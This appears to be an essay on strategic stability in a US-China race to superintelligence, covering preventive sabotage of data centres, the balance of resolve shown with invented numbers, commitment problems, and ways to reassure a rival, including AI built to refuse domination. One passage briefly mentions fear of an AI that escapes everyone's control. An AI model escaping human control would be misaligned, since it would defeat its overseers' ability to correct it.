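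Americans who believe that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate for good should expect a ferocious reaction from China. If Beijing shares that belief, it should be willing to run very large risks to stop the United States. Some advocates of racing seem to leave this out. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States build a healthy lead and then use it to negotiate a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would let this happen without launching a preventive war. That assumption implies that China wants superintelligence enough to race for it but doesn't fear losing the race enough to go to war.

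Officials have underestimated a rival's desperation before. In 1941, the United States cut off most of Japan's oil. Stanley Hornbeck, the State Department's senior adviser on Asia, did not believe that a country would go to war out of desperation, and on 27 November he put the odds against war with Japan by the middle of December at five to one. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor ten days later. Mueller cites this case to show that desperation can drive a state into a disastrous war, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI would feel much as the Japanese did.

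### What China thinks the United States would risk

There is less public evidence about how Chinese officials judge American resolve over AI. The most famous Chinese comment on the balance of resolve concerns Taiwan. In 1995, a senior Chinese officer told Chas Freeman, a former Pentagon official, that the United States would no longer threaten China with nuclear weapons as it had in the 1950s. He said that China could now hit back and that Americans cared more about Los Angeles than Taipei.

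A Chinese planner who applied the same reasoning to AI should expect a stronger American reaction than over Taiwan. Taipei is near China and far from the United States, but the data centres are on American soil, some of them near Washington. The planner might still expect a mild reaction if he saw an AI project as a private company's investment and thought the government could tolerate damage to it.

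A Chinese analyst could find evidence in American behaviour that Washington sees enormous stakes in AI, or that it doesn't. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has also allowed the chip company Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. A government that feared subordination would hardly sell its rival the means to bring it about. The analyst could therefore conclude that American talk of an AI race is mostly salesmanship. He might then underestimate how strongly Washington would respond to sabotage, especially if American officials came to believe their own slogans.

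### Why talk of a winner-takes-all race can backfire

American officials and executives who say that the winner of the AI race will take everything are usually addressing voters, investors or Congress. Chinese leaders hear these statements too, and take them as a forecast of their own subordination, made by the people best placed to know.

The leader's speeches about winning the future may increase the resolve of both sides, but not equally. Suppose that at first the leader values success at 40, and Chinese leaders see a 20 per cent chance that it would subordinate them. The leader's critical risk is about 29 per cent and the laggard's is 12 per cent. A year of such speeches then persuades Americans that success is worth 60 and Chinese leaders that the chance of subordination is 80 per cent. The leader's critical risk rises to about 38 per cent and the laggard's to 48 per cent, so the leader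 has lost its advantage in resolve although the technology has not changed.

Mueller therefore advises a country that leads the race not to oversell the military and coercive potential of AGI while its rival is insecure about it. He admits that this advice is hard to follow, because the US government has little say compared with companies and individuals who gain investment by making the largest possible claims. Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that even if China is not racing now, it may feel that it has to if the American story of a race takes hold.

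Chinese officials are unlikely to believe everything an American chief executive says, and they can ask their own engineers. Actions probably persuade them more than slogans. When Washington blocks China's access to chips, they can see that it takes the contest seriously enough to give up sales. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow China's AI development risk setting off a conflict. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse the circumstances in which it might act to prevent a Chinese AGI, and American analysts have begun to discuss preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. Chinese officials could reasonably infer that coming second would be dangerous.

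Mueller's advice conflicts with what some supporters of MAIM want. Deterrence by sabotage works only if the trailing power believes that an American superintelligence would be a disaster for it. Delaney therefore lists raising China's awareness and concern among the policies that would suit people who prefer a standoff to an American race. The wisdom of alarming Beijing depends on whether one fears an unchecked American project more than a war over it.

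Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, proposes a different way to reduce misjudgement. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what the other side has or intends, and that a faster and more open race could give both countries a shared understanding of the risks. Openness would probably help each side judge the other's capabilities, but it is less clear that it would calm either of them. If the evidence supported the idea of a decisive advantage, China would know for certain that it had a great deal to lose, and a fast race would leave it very little time to do anything except attack. Miles Brundage, another contributor, considers the speed of the race dangerous in itself because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

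### The summits of September and November 2026

The American and Chinese presidents have discussed AI several times, giving each side a chance to explain its fears. They raised the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs. According to the White House, as cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

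Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, but had not discussed how to define it. The division of September remained, and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums it up. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the two leaders holding hands and hugging briefly while disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unsettled.

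The most specific result came out a day later. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

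The meetings show that heads of state now discuss superintelligence. That weakens the argument that policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction, although a leader can discuss something at a summit without believing in it.

Xi's appeals for human control of AI are much weaker evidence of China's stakes than they seem, because he would make the same speech whether he feared an American superintelligence, feared an AI that escapes everyone's control, or just wanted to slow down the country that is ahead. The American decision to tighten limits on AI chips for China just before the Shenzhen summit is better evidence of American stakes, because it lost American companies business and risked spoiling the summit. It suggests that Washington values its lead more than the earlier chip sales implied.

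Faisal (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that "SI" is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI in general. If American officials use this new term for both a good coding assistant and a system that could dominate the world, Chinese analysts may find it even harder to tell which one the United States is boasting about.

The leaders did not say publicly what either would do if the other came close to a decisive advantage, or whether they would treat sabotage of a data centre as an act of war. Bessent stressed that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, but the fear of subordination comes from that competition. A promise that humans will decide on major attacks does not show Washington how much those humans would risk. The two governments may have been franker in private, and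 the new channel would be a natural place for such exchanges.

### When each side is right or wrong about the other

Each side may be right or wrong about the other's stakes, which gives four combinations. In this example, the true critical risk of China, the laggard, is 60 per cent. The United States, the leader, sees an even chance that China would overtake and subordinate it after a halt, so its critical risk is 50 per cent. If the United States wrongly believes that China trusts its nuclear arsenal for protection, it puts China's critical risk at 15 per cent. If China wrongly believes that Americans have only a prize at stake, it puts the American critical risk at 29 per cent.

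| The leader's view of the laggard | The laggard's view of the leader | The error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (60%) | Accurate (50%) | Both rely on the estimate after the stakes have changed |
| Mistaken (15%) | Accurate (50%) | The leader ignores a genuine warning |
| Accurate (60%) | Mistaken (29%) | The laggard attacks and expects the leader to give way too soon |
| Mistaken (15%) | Mistaken (29%) | Both stand firm because each expects the other to give way |

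When both sides judge accurately, the leader should give way early, and there may be no crisis. But an accurate estimate can go out of date. The gap in this example is only ten points, and the leader would close it by becoming slightly more afraid of being overtaken. The laggard would then be making a serious mistake if it still relied on an assessment that was accurate a year earlier.

A leader that misjudges the laggard's stakes repeats the error the United States made in Korea in 1950, when it dismissed China's warnings. It ignores the laggard's warning because it considers the laggard weak and its own intentions good. The laggard knows the leader is fairly resolved, so it doesn't expect an easy victory, but it has too much to lose to back down.

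If only the trailing power misjudges its rival's stakes, it may launch sabotage believing that Washington will back down once the risk of war passes 29 per cent, when Washington would in fact still retaliate at 45 per cent. Japan's leaders made a similar misjudgement in 1941, when many of them hoped that the United States would settle for a negotiated peace after early defeats.

The last combination is the most dangerous. At a 40 per cent risk of war, both governments would still be standing firm, and each would think the other should have given in long ago. Each might then escalate a little further to show its resolve, believing that the other was bluffing and about to yield.

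All these mistakes are underestimates. Overestimates are less likely to start a war, but they do harm too. A leading power that exaggerates China's fear might abandon a project that China would have tolerated, or it might strike first because it thinks an attack is coming anyway. A trailing power that exaggerates American resolve might say nothing about a project it would have fought to stop, and American officials would probably take its silence to mean that China didn't mind.

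## How the size of the lead and the leader's promises change the stakes

Even if both governments judged each other's stakes perfectly, those stakes would keep changing. The laggard's stakes depend on how far behind it is, whether it can hope to catch up, and how it expects the leader to use its advantage.

### From a small lead to an overwhelming one

While the lead is small, the trailing power can reasonably expect to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons why a gap like today's, about half a year, may not grow or matter much. Extra computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller improvements, which would make following easier than pioneering. Followers can also steal or imitate the leader's models. A decisive advantage may also require a very large lead. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at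 level 29.

At this stage the trailing power has its best opportunities for sabotage but little reason to use them. Mazarr notes that most reports on Chinese official thinking show no sign that officials see a strategic defeat approaching.

The laggard loses hope of catching up once the gap starts to widen and it sees no way to close it. A twelve-month gap that is shrinking may worry it less than a six-month gap that is growing. RAND's Two Moonshots exercise put American participants in the laggard's position by asking what they would do if China reached AGI first. Predd and colleagues report that the participants wanted their government to be able to find out quickly whether China's advantage would last.

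As the laggard's stakes rise, its options for sabotage shrink. *Against racing to AGI* expects states to consider both sabotage and missile strikes when a rival seems close to a decisive advantage. It also warns that missiles might be the only method left if the leader secured its project against hackers and saboteurs. The laggard would then badly want to stop the project, but could do so only with missile strikes, the option most likely to start a war.

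If the lead becomes overwhelming, the laggard may be desperate but have no believable threat to make. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block any later attack. In 2024, Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* described a scenario in which mouse-sized drones disable an enemy's nuclear forces while robot factories turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon would doubt most of this, but the laggard could end up in that position even if only part of it came true.

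Invented numbers show how these changes combine. As before, the laggard rates subordination at −60 and nuclear war at −100. The last column uses the earlier formula for sabotage that may fail.

| The leader's lead | Chance of subordination if the laggard does nothing | Critical risk if sabotage were sure to work | Chance that sabotage works | Highest risk of war the laggard would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
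| Small | 10% | 6% | 80% | about 5% |
| Growing | 60% | 36% | 60% | about 25% |
| Overwhelming | 95% | 57% | 5% | about 6% |

The laggard has the most to lose when the lead is overwhelming, but its threat of sabotage is most believable while the lead is growing. The leader is therefore in the most danger while it may feel increasingly safe. It also has a reason to hurry through this period, which gives the laggard a reason to strike before it is sure it needs to.

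### Why two governments can know all the facts and still fight

Powell's models of brinkmanship trace escalation to what each side doesn't know about the other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a cause of war that remains even when both sides know everything. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. But a state that is about to become much stronger can't guarantee that it will keep to that settlement. Its rival expects it to demand more once it can, and may fight while the rival still has a good chance of winning.

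Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 20 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth an average of 48 to it, or 60 per cent of the remaining 80. Next year the rising state could expect 64 from a war, so it would accept no less in a settlement, leaving its rival at most 36. An even split would give each side 50, which is better for both than a war now. The rising state would willingly promise that split, but a year later it could get more by breaking the promise, so the declining state fights now.

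In general, let Δ be the change in the chance of winning, and let d be the share of the disputed value that a war would destroy. If the states care enough about the long run, the declining one fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

In the example, any shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war.

If a war would destroy more than half of what is in dispute, no shift is large enough to satisfy the condition, because a chance of winning can't change by more than 100 percentage points. In Powell's model, the laggard therefore has no reason to start a nuclear war deliberately. But sabotage carries only a risk of nuclear war. If that risk reduced the expected value of what is in dispute by a tenth, a shift of about 11 percentage points would satisfy the condition.

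In 1914, German generals feared that Russia's military expansion, due for completion in 1917, would make a later war unwinnable. The tsar could have promised never to exploit his new strength, but he could not have bound Russia to that promise once the expansion was complete. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that in such cases both states would prefer a guarantee to war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state became dominant.

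Learning more about a rival can even bring war closer. Powell notes that British officials were unsure how much Hitler wanted in 1938. They became more willing to fight as they grew more certain of his aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. A frank conversation between Washington and Beijing could have the same effect if it convinced Chinese leaders that the United States really meant to dominate them.

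The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Powell builds on a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also affects their military strength. If each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the weaker state keeps conceding and never fights. War can break out when a single concession would change the balance abruptly, as giving up a mountain pass might. A long series of slightly better AI models resembles the small concessions, while an intelligence recursion resembles giving up the pass. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually, fighting may never look better to the laggard than conceding a little more, even if it ends up conceding a great deal.

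In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a qualification to this theory that he developed with Alexandre Debs. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments, not from economic growth. A state will not make such an investment if it expects its rival to notice and attack, so preventive war requires some uncertainty about what the state is doing.

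This is close to the reasoning behind MAIM, since a leader that could not hide a recursion would hesitate to start one. But the argument fits AI only partly, because companies develop AI mainly to make money, and a data centre running a recursion may look much like one answering customers' questions. The shift in power could be a by-product of ordinary business, and hard to see until late.

### China's hope of catching up and Russia's lack of it

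Chinese leaders can hope to close a six-month gap, but Russian leaders can't, because Russia has no company near the frontier. That gives Russia more reason than China to attack, as Delaney suggests, but it also means a slightly larger or smaller American lead makes little direct difference to Moscow.

The gap between the United States and China may matter more to Russia than how far Russia trails either. If the two stay close, neither can easily dominate the world, and Russia can rely on Chinese technology. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. If the United States pulled far ahead of both countries, China could no longer offer Russia much protection. American measures that slow China could therefore alarm Russia too.

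Russia would also have to sabotage two projects to be safe from both. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, Russia would have a 25 per cent chance of stopping both. If subordination were otherwise certain, this would lower the highest risk of war it would accept from about 43 to about 27 per cent. Russia might do better to help China keep up instead.

Different events would change China's and Russia's fears. Chinese leaders have reason to watch American AI models and China's supply of chips. Russia's independence depends on its nuclear weapons, so a breakthrough in tracking submarines might frighten Russian leaders far more than a new record on an AI test.

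### How chip controls and the distillation dispute affect China's hopes

American policy can change China's estimate of its chances of catching up. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. In early December, Congress was considering tighter controls, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

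Distillation is another way to keep up. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

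If the American official is right, effectively blocking distillation would widen the gap a good deal and give Chinese leaders much more reason to worry. If distillation is only one factor, Chinese companies could lose access to American models and still stay fairly close. Beijing can ask its own engineers which account is true, so it may know better than Washington how threatening the American measures are.

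Both measures could weaken the leader's position in a contest of resolve. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of subordination at 30 per cent while their companies can rent American chips and distil American models, and at 50 per cent if they lose both. Losing both then raises China's critical risk from 18 to 30 per cent. American officials would also have less reason to fear that China would overtake them during a halt. If they lower their estimate of that danger from 50 to 20 per cent, the American critical risk falls from 50 to about 37 per cent. The American advantage in resolve therefore shrinks from 32 points to about 7.

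These controls may still be worth having, because a longer lead makes the leader less likely to lose the race. They are also reversible, since Washington can grant more or fewer licences, and it could offer them in exchange for limits on the most dangerous research. Washington would find it harder to restore China's hope after an intelligence recursion had run for six months.

### How much a promise of restraint would have to achieve

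The leader could also keep its lead but try to make it less frightening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. They call such a use of AI "trampling".

They concede that reassurance would probably fail if a rival was sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to abuse it. But a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would abuse it. Each doubt reduces how much trust a promise has to create.

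Suppose the laggard could stop the project by sabotage that would certainly work but carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. On the usual scale, it would act only if it put the chance of subordination above about 17 per cent. If the leader will certainly gain a decisive advantage, it must persuade the laggard that the chance of abuse is below that figure to avoid sabotage. Now suppose the laggard sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that the leader would get it. The leader then only has to bring the perceived chance of abuse below about 56 per cent.

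A promise also needs to last only as long as the rival is vulnerable. Suppose a rival sees a 5 per cent chance each year that American intentions will turn hostile. The total risk is about 14 per cent for China if it expects to catch up in three years, but about 79 per cent for Russia if it expects to be vulnerable for thirty. A promise that is good enough for China might therefore be nearly useless to Russia.

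Patell and Guest write mainly about governments, although companies are building the AI. They think this matters less than it seems, because rivals may not distinguish a company from its government. For example, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go.

### Costly signals and two reasons they may fail

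Promises are easy to make, so governments often try to prove their intentions by accepting a disadvantage. Patell and Guest adapt a classification of these efforts by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on research into making AI follow rules |
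| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that research programme for years |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets some or all of this back by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a third party |

Sunk and instalment costs can show that a state is willing to fight, but they are poor evidence of restraint. An aggressive leader wants to avoid a preventive attack at least as much as a peaceful leader does, because it expects to dominate later. It would therefore be willing to bear the same costs and then break its promise. A penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If the leader would gain 40 by breaking its promise, a penalty of 30 would still leave it 10 better off.

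Such a penalty is hard to set because powerful AI could make the gains from domination enormous and today's penalties trivial. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A deposit of $1 trillion would be about 3 per cent of America's annual output now, but only 0.3 per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger. Reputation also matters less to a country that dominates the world, because it needs other countries' trust less.

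The type shift problem is that intentions can change. A president may sincerely promise restraint and then lose an election, or may come to enjoy the new power. In the model by Patell and Guest, p is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive, c is what a preventive conflict would cost the laggard, and V is what it would lose if the leader trampled it. The laggard holds back only if

p ≤ c / V.

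If the laggard loses 10 on average from a conflict and 60 from subordination, the limit is again about 17 per cent.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty illustrates both problems. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's missiles. By the time the United States withdrew in 2002, the Soviet Union had collapsed and a different president wanted defences against smaller states. The treaty allowed withdrawal, so the United States broke no promise, but a Russian official would have good reason to remember that American restraint ended about a decade after the balance of power changed.

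Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, none of them sufficient alone. Washington could appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more control over the decision to strike first. It could also stop hiding the most secret AI-derived weapons programmes from most members of the congressional committees that oversee defence and intelligence. Some of these steps could backfire by making it seem that the United States has such weapons or soon will.

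### Removing the option of domination

A more ambitious approach would make domination impossible instead of only discouraging it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI that lacked the abilities needed for domination, such as designing new superweapons, or AI that had those abilities but refused to use them against another country's sovereignty, even if its operators asked it to.

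Developers already write documents that describe how a model should behave, and could add respect for sovereignty to them. But they can't yet make models follow such rules reliably. It is also hard to tell which abilities are dangerous, because AI that speeds up ordinary science may also produce inventions with military uses.

Verification might be harder still. Chinese inspectors would need to know that the American systems they examined were safe and that nobody had changed them afterwards. They would also need to know that no secret system existed, which could require monitoring computing power across the United States. Because AI helps build its successors, the guarantee would have to hold for every new generation. A method for making an AI's principles permanent could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

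Patell and Guest also explore ideas they admit are far outside normal security policy, such as putting American chips in a country that Washington doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Washington would then have to overpower the rival and recover the chips at the same time. The arrangement would avoid the problem of when to return a deposit, since the chips could stay abroad indefinitely. But it would give every enemy of the United States a tempting target, as Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres showed.

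Another idea is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Its owner would be tempted to trick it into unlocking, and the enemy to trick it into staying locked. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that switches itself off inside another country's airspace, would be easier to check. Patell and Guest also propose automatic penalties, such as a device that cuts power to important military data centres if it detects an American first strike. They compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

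Hendrycks and Khoja don't trust a rival's promises and would rather rely on the threat of sabotage. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. Hendrycks and Khoja currently have the stronger argument about complete guarantees, because nobody knows how to make or verify one. Their case is weaker against partial reassurance, which may be enough to keep an uncertain rival from attacking.

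### Why powerful states struggle to make believable promises

Strength makes a state's threats easier to believe but its promises harder to believe. Cebul and colleagues explain that a stronger state is more likely to win a war, so it can more easily carry out its threat. For the same reason, it can more easily come back with new demands.

They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands administered by Japan. Some read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over different islands, while others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more concessions.

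In the experiment, greater Chinese power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so. A record of restraint made the assurances more believable. Participants were more willing to accept China's demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance. They were ordinary citizens responding to a story, but the experiment varied power and past behaviour separately, and the two rarely change separately in historical cases.

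In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls the same difficulty the "assurance dilemma" and illustrates it with efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from developing nuclear weapons. He finds that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time. He argues that targets often refuse because they expect to be punished even if they comply.

Libya shows how a promise can look good and later fail. Cebul and colleagues recount that before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003, he asked Washington more than once to promise not to try to overthrow him, and it gave that promise. In 2011, under a different president and during a civil war, the United States joined the military intervention that helped overthrow him. Governments with something to give up probably remember this.

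An AI leader's dilemma would worsen as its project succeeded. Each new capability would make its threat to punish sabotage more believable and its promise of restraint less so. Cebul and colleagues recommend building a reputation for restraint, which can clear up doubts about a state's intentions. But they accept that such a reputation solves a commitment problem like the one Powell describes only if the state values it enough to keep its word. A leader with a decisive advantage might not value its reputation that much.

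### Restraint by both sides, and being able to survive an attack

Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, bases stability on both countries' ability to withstand shocks. He calls for commitments not to attack AI projects, better intelligence, and a broad effort to protect society against AI-related dangers. He accepts that promises alone can't overcome the distrust between Washington and Beijing, and treats them as a basis for further steps. These could include cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons, and visible restraint in using new capabilities.

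Mazarr also wants each side to keep the ability to retaliate, as both superpowers did in the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Their "Rideout" strategy is meant to avoid disaster however quickly AGI arrives, and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards.

Both proposals are written for the United States, and greater American resilience has mixed effects on a frightened laggard. Protecting American data centres weakens the laggard's threat but does not reduce its fear of subordination, and the laggard may feel it has to act before the protection is complete. In the earlier example of a growing lead, cutting the chance of successful sabotage from 60 to 30 per cent would lower the risk of war the laggard would accept from about 25 to about 14 per cent, but its stakes would stay the same.

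The laggard has less at stake when it is more resilient. If China could defend its networks, keep its nuclear forces safe and go on developing AI, losing the race would harm it less. Washington could help by, for example, not trying to track every Chinese submarine, although American admirals would strongly object. Because this restraint would be a real sacrifice, it would signal peaceful intentions better than a speech would.

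### Does reassurance reward threats?

If the United States offers guarantees because China has threatened sabotage, Chinese leaders may conclude that threats work and issue more of them, and other countries may draw the same conclusion. This is a serious objection to any policy that looks like a retreat.

Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States. A preventive war would probably do the United States great harm even if it won, so the question is whether keeping the option of dominating a rival is worth that danger. They note that at times during the Cold War, Washington designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to maximize its chance of winning a nuclear war.

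The balance of resolve supports their reply. Suppose 5 of the 40 points the leader hopes to gain would come from dominating its rival. If the leader gave up those 5 points, its critical risk would fall from about 29 to about 26 per cent. If the laggard then put the chance of subordination at 30 per cent instead of 100, its critical risk would fall from 60 to 18 per cent. The leader would go from much less resolved than the laggard to more resolved, and could keep its project. If the laggard had made its threat in the hope of stopping the project, it would have gained safety but little else.

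The calculation assumes that the laggard believes the promise and that the leader cares little about domination. To keep the promise, a leader that mainly wanted to dominate would have to give up most of what it hoped to gain, so the laggard would find the promise hard to believe.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that once the United States can reliably bind itself, rivals may also press it to make other promises, perhaps about Taiwan or trade. They suggest developing methods that apply only to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. Offering a guarantee early would also help. It would look less like a reward for threats if Washington offered it before anyone had threatened its data centres, and rivals would be easier to reassure while they still doubted that a decisive advantage was possible.
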